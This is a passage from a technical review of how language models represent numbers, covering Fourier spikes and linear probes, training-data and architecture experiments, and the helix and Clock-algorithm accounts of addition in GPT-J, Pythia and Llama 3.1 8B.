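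Counts could enter an embedding directly. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves, one table of vectors serves as both the input embeddings and the output layer, so the logit for 100 is the dot product of the model's final vector with the embedding of 100. Training can make common numbers more likely on average by giving them embeddings that produce larger dot products. If a direction in the embeddings encodes frequency this way, the values along it will spike at the same numbers as the counts.

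Such a direction would help little in finding remainders. If it perfectly separated multiples of 10 from all other numbers but did nothing else, a mod-10 probe could classify every multiple of 10 correctly but would have to guess among nine digits for the rest. Its accuracy would be 20%, which corresponds to a kappa of 11%.

### A spike is necessary but not sufficient

The difference between spectral and geometric convergence comes down to two kinds of scatter. Take the numbers from 0 to N − 1, where N is divisible by T, and sort them into T classes by their remainder after division by T. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding in the class with remainder r, and μ the average over all the numbers. Write $p_r = \mu_r - \mu$ for the offset of a class average from the overall average, and $q_n = e(n) - \mu_{n \bmod T}$ for the offset of a single embedding from its class average. The two kinds of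 scatter that Fu and colleagues use are then

$$S_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r} p_r\, p_r^\top, \qquad S_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} q_n\, q_n^\top.$$

The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far apart the class averages are, and the within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how widely the embeddings in each class spread around their average. A linear probe works well when the averages are far apart and each class is compact.

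To measure the spikes, they add up the power at all the frequencies that fit a whole number of cycles into T integers, leaving out frequency zero:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \|F_{\ell/T}\|^2.$$

Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- When $\Phi_T = 0$, the class averages all coincide ($S_B = 0$), and the accuracy of a linear mod-T probe cannot exceed 1/T.
- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are an N divisible by T and embeddings e(n) for which $\Phi_T > C$, yet no linear classifier with T classes has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

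In words, a probe cannot succeed without some power at the right periods, but even an enormous amount of power does not guarantee success.

The first part relies on the identity $\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \Phi_T/N$, where the trace Tr sums the scatter over all dimensions. Averaging the embeddings of 7, 17, 27 and so on keeps any pattern that repeats every ten integers and cancels all other waves. If no pattern repeats every ten integers, the ten averages, one for each final digit, are equal.

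Equal averages guarantee failure only for probes fitted by standard methods such as logistic regression or least squares. For example, suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the one-dimensional embeddings −2, 2, 1, −1, 1 and −1. The embeddings of even numbers and of odd numbers both average zero, so $\Phi_2 = 0$, yet a rule that classifies numbers with positive embeddings as even is right for four of the six. This exception does not affect the experiments, because all the trained models have spikes.

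### A worked example

For the second part, Fu and colleagues place every number on a single line:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor.$$

The first term depends on the remainder when n is divided by T. The second counts how many complete blocks of T lie below n. With T = 10, the number 347 has remainder 7 and block number 34. The comparison uses N = 1000 and A = 5, with B set to either 0.03 or 31.

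| | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of 347 | 36.02 | 1089 |
| Range of the numbers ending in 7 | 35 to 37.97 | 35 to 3104 |
| Between-class scatter | 206.25 | 206.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.75 | 800,753 |
| $\Phi_{10}$ | 206,250 | 206,250 |
| Best linear accuracy | 100% | 10.9% |

When B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 occupy a narrow band that ends before 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40. Nine cuts separate the ten last digits perfectly. When B is 31, the numbers ending in 7 lie 31 units apart, at 35, 66, 97 and so on, and the numbers ending in each of the other digits have the same spacing.

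A linear classifier can't reliably identify the last digit in this second arrangement. It computes a score $w_c x + b_c$ for each digit c and outputs the digit with the highest score. As x increases, the highest of ten straight lines can change at most nine times, so the classifier divides the range of x into at most ten intervals and assigns one digit to each. Any long interval contains all ten last digits in nearly equal numbers, so even the best division classifies only 109 of the 1000 numbers correctly.

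The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, about 65,000, because the block number is constant within each block of ten and contributes nothing at that frequency. It does contribute at the adjacent frequencies, where the power rises from almost zero to about 25,000 when B is 31, so the peak remains but stands out less.

The example has only one dimension, so the probe cannot separate the remainder from the block number. Real embeddings have many, and a probe can ignore directions in which numbers vary for other reasons. What matters is the best ratio of the two scatters along any single direction v:

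$$R = \max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_r (v \cdot p_r)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (v \cdot q_n)^2}.$$

A power spectrum does not determine this ratio, because it sums power over all dimensions and discards the directions. Fu and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the ratio from $\Phi_T$ and the smallest within-class variance. The bounds differ by a factor of (T − 1) · cond($S_W$), where the condition number cond($S_W$) is the largest within-class variance in any direction divided by the smallest. When within-class variance differs greatly across directions, the spectrum barely constrains how well the probe can succeed.

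### Changing the text

To see what produces geometric convergence in practice, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters from scratch on roughly 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. All the runs used Llama 3's multi-digit tokenizer. They first altered what the model could learn from the text, using the same 12-layer transformer each time.

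| Training condition | Mod-10 kappa (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| At most 1 number token per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8 |
| Unigram replacement | chance |

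Every condition preserved the Fourier spikes, so the spectrum gives no hint of these differences.

Unigram replacement, the most drastic change, replaces each number token with one drawn at random from the corpus's number tokens, in proportion to their frequency. The number 100 remains as common as before, but it is now as likely to follow "born in March" as "a temperature of". The model can still learn how common each number is, but nothing else that distinguishes one number from another. Spikes alongside chance-level probe accuracy are what one would expect if the model had learned only these frequencies.

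Swapping numbers is less destructive. It keeps the words in place but replaces the numbers in each training sequence with an unbroken run of numbers from other documents. For example, 10, 20 and 30 from a table might appear, in that order, in a page about a football match. This preserves patterns among successive numbers but removes the connection between a number and the words around it. Kappa falls from 85.4 to 28.8, so that connection matters a great deal, though the model still learns something from number sequences alone.

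The segment experiments instead limit the information the model gets from other numbers. They leave the text unchanged but block attention between segments that each contain at most a set number of number tokens. With a limit of one, the model can use the words around a number but no other numbers. This limit also separates the tokens of longer numbers, such as the 198 and 7 of 1987. The model still reaches 45.0 for mod 10 and 85.9 for mod 2. With up to eight number tokens per segment, it reaches 77.2, close to the original result.

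Shorter windows reduce the context available from both words and numbers. With a two-token window, the model can use only the token before the one it predicts, but it still reaches a kappa of 40.6. Kappa rises steadily with longer windows. No single source of context accounts for the original score, and the perturbations do not show which words help to distinguish a number ending in 3 from one ending in 4.

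The original transformer's other scores show how much the results depend on using a linear probe. Its kappa was 96.1 for mod 2 but only 63.5 for mod 5, lower than its 85.4 for mod 10, even though the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. Merging the mod-10 probe's answers (2 with 7, 3 with 8 and so on) would give a mod-5 kappa of at least 83. A linear mod-5 probe cannot merge answers this way, so it has to fit the numbers ending in 2 and those ending in 7 into one region, and the positions of the embeddings evidently make this difficult. The score for mod 4 was 34.9, while mod 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance.

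Spikes and probe accuracy both rose gradually during training, so on ordinary text, a model begins to separate the last digits while the spikes are still growing.

### Changing the model and the optimizer

Fu and colleagues then returned to the original text and varied the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes. They compared the transformer with three architectures that process text in order and keep a running state: Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which are recent and update the state linearly, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. The optimizers were AdamW, which is standard, and Muon, a newer one designed for weight matrices.

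| Model | Mod-10 kappa with Muon (%) | Mod-10 kappa with AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | not tested | near chance |

All four have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's are the most prominent. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter is about a hundred times smaller, so it is a real counterpart to the constructed example. Its spectrum also closely resembles that of the raw counts, which suggests that its embeddings capture little about numbers beyond how common they are.

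Reducing the LSTM to four layers made no difference, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised kappa from chance to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10. The condition number of $S_W$ fell from 8569 to 1048. The transformer remained well ahead for mod 5 and mod 10. Its residual stream uses the same kind of addition, so residual connections may account for part of the apparent difference between recurrent networks and transformers. The original LSTM was also smaller, with 101 million parameters outside the embedding table compared with the transformer's 189 million.

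Muon helped the transformer and Gated DeltaNet but slightly hurt Mamba-2, so neither optimizer is better in general. Muon's effect on how the embeddings arranged numbers must be indirect, through the rest of the network, because AdamW updated the embedding table at the same learning rate in both the Muon and AdamW runs.

Two older methods, trained on the same text, scored between the LSTM and the transformer. Word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting which words occur near each other, had a mod-10 kappa of 29.3. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), a table of how much more often two words occur together than expected by chance, had 27.1. A transformer trained without any two numbers appearing together did better than both methods.

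Geometric convergence also accompanied faster learning of arithmetic. Fu and colleagues further trained two of the transformers, the one trained on the original text and the one trained with unigram replacement, on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on the original text learned markedly faster in both tasks. This is only modest evidence that the linear arrangement itself is useful, because unigram replacement also removes everything else that text could teach a model about particular numbers. Isolating the effect of the arrangement would require changing it while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

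### How co-occurrence can produce a circle

These experiments establish that context matters without explaining why it should produce an orderly arrangement. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation for months, years and places. They start from how often words i and j occur near each other, $P_{ij}$, and from the words' separate frequencies, $P_i$ and $P_j$. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec approximately learn the main patterns in the matrix

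$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

Months have a simple pattern in this matrix. January occurs with February about as readily as June does with July, so the entry for two months depends mainly on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. If $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$, with December followed by January, then multiplying the matrix by a wave gives back the same wave, scaled by a constant:

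$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\, e^{2\pi i_0 k j/12} = \lambda_k\, e^{2\pi i_0 k i/12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d C(d)\, e^{-2\pi i_0 k d/12}.$$

Here $i_0$ is the square root of −1, k is the number of cycles per year, and d runs over the twelve possible intervals. The main patterns in the matrix are therefore sines and cosines. Because nearby months occur together most often, the wave with one cycle per year has the largest constant. Its sine and cosine become the two strongest coordinates of the embeddings and place the twelve months on a circle.

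Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B. When they set the entries for months occurring together to zero, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in the right circular order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" favour particular seasons, and their links to the months are enough to recover the order. Ten seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. The partial success of Fu and colleagues' one-number segments is similar, in that surrounding words can supply some of the structure when the items never appear together.

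The matrix can also explain the failure under unigram replacement. When numbers are drawn at random, every number has the same expected relation to every word after adjusting for its frequency, so only noise in M distinguishes 7 from 8. The spikes can persist because a language model must still learn the frequencies that M divides out.

For the number line, though, the theory does not predict a circle of ten. Karkada and colleagues treat numbers and years as open sequences, which do not return to their starting point. When association falls off exponentially with distance, the predicted coordinates are still waves, with amplitude

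$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}},$$

where $k_n$ is how fast the nth wave oscillates and σ is how far associations reach. The amplitude declines steadily as the waves become faster. This produces a smooth, slightly rippled curve, with no peak at period 10. A peak would require an extra association at intervals of 10, 20 and 30, for instance if 40 occurred with 50 more than with 47. Even then, round numbers would break the symmetry, because 40 and 50 are likely to go together more strongly than 43 and 53. History breaks it for years in a similar way, and the years of the two world wars appear as kinks in the curve.

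Gemma 2 2B's single-digit tokenizer also directly affects its year representations. Karkada and colleagues compared the model's vectors for different years, taken at the final token of prompts such as "In the year 1735". Years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had unusually similar vectors, which they attribute to the separate digit tokens. The Wikipedia embeddings, which treat each year as one word, follow the smooth curve. Gemma 2's vectors follow that curve too, but with this repeating pattern added.

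### Counts, context and the tokenizer

Shared spikes are therefore weak evidence that models converge on a useful structure, even when the models are as different as GloVe and Llama 4, because they all learned from text with a surplus of round numbers. How often each number appears in text could also explain much of the perfect overlap that Štefánik and colleagues found among each model's 63 strongest frequencies. A surplus of multiples of 100 adds power at every multiple of 1/100, and larger numbers generally appear less often, which adds power at low frequencies.

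A linear mod-10 probe needs more than number frequencies to succeed. Unigram replacement preserved the counts but reduced the probe to chance, so the near-perfect scores of large pretrained models on mod 2, 5 and 10 are hard to explain by frequency alone. Those models must have learned from the contexts in which numbers occur. But those contexts also reflect human habits, and a model may separate last digits because doing so helps it predict text, whether or not it ever adds. Geometric convergence in these runs therefore rules out the simplest data explanation, based on counts, but not one based on co-occurrence.

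The runs are less informative about the tokenizer, because Fu and colleagues used Llama 3's tokenizer in all of them. The LSTM and the transformer trained with unigram replacement both had a separate token for every number from 0 to 999 and still failed the mod-10 probe, so multi-digit tokens are not sufficient for geometric convergence. These experiments do not test whether such tokens are necessary.

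## Interventions on the number helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Spectra and probes can reveal periodic structure in a model's number vectors, but they can't show whether the model uses it. To test this, researchers alter the structure while the model runs and see how its answers change. Most of this work studies addition in models with multi-digit tokenizers, so it can show whether those models use the structure in the same way, but it can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. The main hypothesis comes from much smaller networks.

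### Two ways to add on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7. The network saw 30% of all pairs in training and eventually answered almost all the rest correctly. Its embeddings placed each number a on several circles at angles wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k took five different values. The attention and MLP layers then combined the two numbers according to the identities

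$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Finally, the network gave each candidate answer c a logit built from cos(w(a+b−c)) at five frequencies w. The five cosines all equal 1 at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

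Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm, because it adds angles in the way that three hours added to ten o'clock gives one o'clock. They also found that a network with fixed, uniform attention learned a different method for sums modulo 59. This method, the Pizza algorithm, averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. The two algorithms produce different logits:

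$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It falls to zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, and the Pizza algorithm then cannot identify the answer. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the uniform-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

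The distinction between Clock and Pizza networks may be less sharp. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks from the Pizza study and grouped their first-layer neurons by frequency. The inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc in both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, as they would if both networks added the two points. They conclude that networks do not naturally learn the pure Clock form, in which attention itself outputs the angle of the sum. Their work builds on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which describes a single algorithm for both kinds of network. This is consistent with Nanda's group finding sines and cosines of a + b, because those appeared one step later, in the neurons' outputs.

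Finding circles for a, b and a + b in a language model therefore does not show how the model computes a + b from a and b.

### Filtering frequencies out of GPT-2 XL

Ordinary addition never wraps around, so it doesn't obviously require representing numbers on circles. Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for such circles in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", using numbers up to 260 so that every answer was a single token. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly.

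The output of each attention layer and MLP can be converted into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520. A Fourier transform of these logits showed spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 for both attention and MLPs. In the sum 15 + 93 = 108, for example, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher logits to even numbers, while attention in layer 40 gave higher logits to numbers with the correct remainder mod 5 and mod 10. The MLPs also had strong long-period components, which gave higher logits to numbers of roughly the right size.

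To test whether the model needed these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. They replaced each attention or MLP output with the closest vector that contributed nothing to the number logits at the chosen frequencies. Waves with a period below about 10.4 counted as fast, including those of period 10. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent.

| Filtered outputs | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
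|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs only | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The model needed slow waves from the MLPs but not from attention. Without the MLPs' slow waves, it usually got the last digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves from attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Removing the fast waves from both did far more damage than removing them from either alone, so the MLPs must also carry some information about the last digit.

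Part of this damage is unavoidable. If a model gives 108 a much higher logit than both 107 and 109, its logits must change quickly from one number to the next, so they contain high-frequency waves regardless of how the model calculated the answer. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a periodic method. The contrast between attention and MLPs and the concentration of power at a few periods are more informative. When the experimenters kept only the wave of period 2, the model still gave an answer of the right parity 99.59% of the time. When they kept only the wave of period 520, its answers clustered around the correct number but matched it less than 4% of the time.

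The spikes came from pretraining. The same GPT-2 XL architecture, trained on the addition questions from random weights, reached 94.44% accuracy. It had no spikes in its embeddings or logits, and its wrong answers were off by at most 2. The much smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from random weights. With its pretrained embeddings frozen and all other weights trained from random values, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretrained embeddings help, but they also contain information about magnitude, so the experiment does not isolate the contribution of the waves.

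Models without fine-tuning show similar signs. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 four solved examples before each question, and found spikes at the same periods. Of the wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. These errors suggest that a model obtains the last digit separately from the rest, but adding decimal digits one by one could also produce them.

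### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced this loose collection of waves with an explicit formula for each number's vector. They tested three pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In GPT-J, the residual stream after the first layer had Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the direction of greatest variation also rose almost in a straight line with the number. The formula combines both features:

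$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^\top,$$
$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

Here $h_a^l$ is the residual stream at the token for the number $a$ just before layer $l$, and $B(a)$ is a list of values that depends only on $a$. The matrix $C$ assigns each value a direction in the residual stream. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles while moving steadily forward. The full version has nine terms and uses periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 because it was strong in the spectrum and because people write numbers in base 10.

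To fit the helix, principal component analysis (PCA) first reduces the residual stream to 100 dimensions. Linear regression then finds the coefficients that best predict those 100 coordinates from B(a), and converting the coefficients back to the full residual stream gives C. Each layer of each model has its own C, so two models can share the periods of the helix without sharing any directions.

The helix is a stricter description than a separate vector for each last digit. Ten arbitrary vectors, measured from their average, can span nine dimensions. The helix has only five for the last digit, two each for periods 10 and 5 and one for period 2, whose sine is zero at every integer. It leaves out the periods of 3⅓ and 2½, which an arbitrary set of digit vectors would generally need. A helix that works well in patching is therefore evidence for a more specific structure than the base-10 spectrum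 alone.

### Patching the helix into GPT-J

To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix's approximation of a number's vector into a sum with a different first number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. Patching in the original vector should normally give the largest effect. They also tried three other approximations: the vector's nine strongest principal components, the helix's circles without its straight line, and a nine-term polynomial in the number.

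The table gives the average increase in the logit at the best layer for each of six tasks.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Original vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
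| x − a = 0, solve for x | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix preserved 86% of the original vector's effect, compared with 74% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding comparison because it keeps each number's actual position along the nine directions of greatest variation, whereas the helix places all hundred numbers by one formula. The circles alone preserved 82%, so the straight line adds little. The polynomial can represent magnitude accurately but not a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and its low score shows that the model's addition depends on more than magnitude.

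Several controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and the helix still did better than PCA. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. The method also worked for the second number in the sum. They also fitted a helix of period 100 to all the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. Each landed close to its correct position, with 93 falling between 89 and 95.

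In GPT-J, removing the helix from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. This suggests that addition in the model depends on the helix, and that the helix contains most of the information required.

However, the helix did worse than PCA for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for x, even though the answer in the last case is just the number a itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that GPT-J's number vectors must contain useful structure that the helix misses. None of the approximations they compared encoded the tens and units digits separately, so their comparison shows that a helix is better than a smooth curve or the strongest principal components, but not that it is better than a code for decimal digits.

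The fit was much better after the first layer than on the raw embeddings, so the first layer evidently changes the number vectors before the model adds the numbers.

### Adding 47 and 38 by angles

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by using the Clock algorithm on each circle of the helix. For example, it would compute 47 + 38 = 85 by adding the two numbers' angles on each circle. An increase of 1 is a rotation of 36° on the circle of period 10 and 3.6° on the circle of period 100.

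| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Angle of the sum | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, the same as 180° | all numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85, 185 |

For 47 + 38, the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. Since 7 + 8 = 15, the total goes past a full turn and leaves 5. The circle of period 100 includes the carry because it adds both full numbers, which gives 85.

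A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs the identities from the modular networks. On the circle of period 10, 47 has cosine −0.309 and sine −0.951, and 38 has cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The cosine of the sum is

$$(-0.309)(0.309) - (-0.951)(-0.951) = -1,$$

and its sine is zero, which together give 180°. Every term multiplies a coordinate of 47 by a coordinate of 38, which a network cannot do just by adding the two vectors together.

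Using several circles also makes the method less sensitive to noise. An error of 5° on the circle of period 100 would turn 306° into 301°, which is closest to 84. But the circle of period 10 still indicates a last digit of 5, and the nearest such number is 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested adding along a straight line instead. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, then added positions on it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

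The circles also suggest that wrong answers near the correct one are most likely to be off by 10. Suppose the correct answer is 85 and each candidate c is scored by summing cos(2π(85 − c)/T) over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Then 85 scores 4, 75 and 95 score 3.81, and 84 and 86 score only 1.12. GPT-J's errors follow this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% were too high by 10.

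Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against missed carries as the cause. They suspect that the model makes mistakes when it converts the helix for the sum into logits. The logits also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

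All four periods divide 100, so 85 and 185 occupy the same point on every circle, and only the helix's linear component can distinguish them. Some of GPT-J's neurons also affect the logits with a period of about 200, which may help distinguish answers below 100 from those above.

### Four steps through GPT-J's layers

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through them in four steps:

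1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token of the prompt. (An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which copies different information.)
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert the new helix into logits for the answer.

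The evidence for the later steps comes from the last token. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b preserved more of the residual stream's effect on the answer than 27 principal components did. This strongly suggests that the model has calculated something close to the sum by those layers.

To find out what each component does, the experimenters compared its total effect on the answer with its direct effect, which excludes anything that passes through later components. In layers 14 to 18, the MLP outputs increasingly resembled the helix for a + b, and most of their effect was indirect. From layer 19, the helix fit the outputs less well and more of their effect was direct. Eleven of the 28 MLPs recovered 95% of the effect of all of them.

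Attention plays a smaller part. Twenty of the model's 448 heads recovered 84% of the effect of all the heads. Eleven of the twenty mainly carried the helices for a and b, and five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, wrote the a + b helix to the logits. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, carried all three helices and may help build the a + b helix.

Within the MLPs, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts correctly when they fixed all the others at their average values. They then described the input to each of these neurons with a formula based on the helix:

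$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right) \right].$$

The constants c and d set the size and position of each wave and differ from neuron to neuron. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the formula's values preserved about 75% of the performance. The terms for a and b were larger in neurons before layer 19, and the terms for a + b were larger from layer 19 on. This fits the division between building the helix and reading from it.

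These fits show that the neurons respond periodically to the operands and the sum, but not that they carry out a rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. A Pizza-like method or a large collection of simple rules could also turn helices for a and b into one for a + b.

### The same test in Pythia and Llama

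The helix for the operands carries over to Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, where patching with the helix or the circles mostly did better than patching with PCA or the polynomial with the same number of terms. The intervention results therefore agree across the three models, at least for this part of the calculation. They agree only on the periods and the general shape, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a new matrix C for each model.

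The three models differ more in how they represent the answer. The helix for a + b described the last token well in GPT-J and Pythia, but less well in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms, and suggest its gated MLPs as the reason. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, rather than one as in GPT-J and Pythia, then applies the non-linear function to one of them and multiplies the result by the other.

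The paper did not test this explanation, and gating is not an obvious obstacle to the Clock algorithm, because the identities require products of a term in a and a term in b, which a gated neuron can compute directly. Llama also differs from the other two models in its training and its much higher accuracy. The detailed tracing of heads, MLPs and neurons covered only GPT-J, so the four steps are not established for Pythia or Llama.

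### Addition neurons in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that resembles the missing step. They began with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places round the circle on which language models arrange the months.

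Patching supports this account. When Feucht and colleagues patched Llama's internal result for a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually output the sum, such as 14, and never a month. Sometimes it output 114 instead. They suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds digit in questions about months, where sums are always small. The helix's periods fit this explanation, because 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle whose period divides 100.

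The addition takes place largely in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. Probes there recovered the position of the sum on circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In that MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, wrote strongly to the directions that control the answer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

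The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which responds with one period and writes to the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, each group's outputs add up to a vector that points towards 22 on that group's circle. Two of the neurons handle parity, and removing them from Llama shifts some probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers.

This comes closer than the GPT-J account to explaining how a model adds angles, because it identifies the neurons and shows their combined output. It also weakens the case that gating makes Llama less likely to use circles. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the neurons used one of their weighted sums for the first number and the other for the second, as multiplication would require. But in ordinary addition, both weighted sums responded to both numbers in all 28 neurons. The trigonometric identities are therefore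 still a plausible interpretation, but no one has traced the calculation term by term.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the answer by moving the layer 18 vector to the position of a different sum on each circle. The answers shifted towards the target, even in questions about months and weekdays, which they had not used to train the probes. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation.

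A different intervention suggests that the circles account for most of the effect in Llama. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used training to find a small set of directions along which swapping values between two prompts also swaps the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions most closely aligned with Fourier waves recovered 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, which handles numbers digit by digit, they recovered 23%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Llama was about to write the whole answer and Gemma only its first digit.

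### Is it really a helix?

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared the helix with other shapes in the same three models. They examined residual stream vectors at the equals sign as the models added and multiplied numbers from 0 to 99. For each quantity, such as an operand, a carry or a digit of the answer, they calculated how well each shape fit the vectors, with a penalty for unnecessary flexibility.

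Out of 1,457 comparisons, a ribbon came first in 1,208, a torus in 230, and a plain helix in only two. The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes as the number increases, and the torus combines two circles of different periods. The result is less of a problem for the earlier helix than it may seem, because the plain helix in this test had only one period, while the earlier one had four. Kumar and colleagues regard their result as a refinement of the helix.

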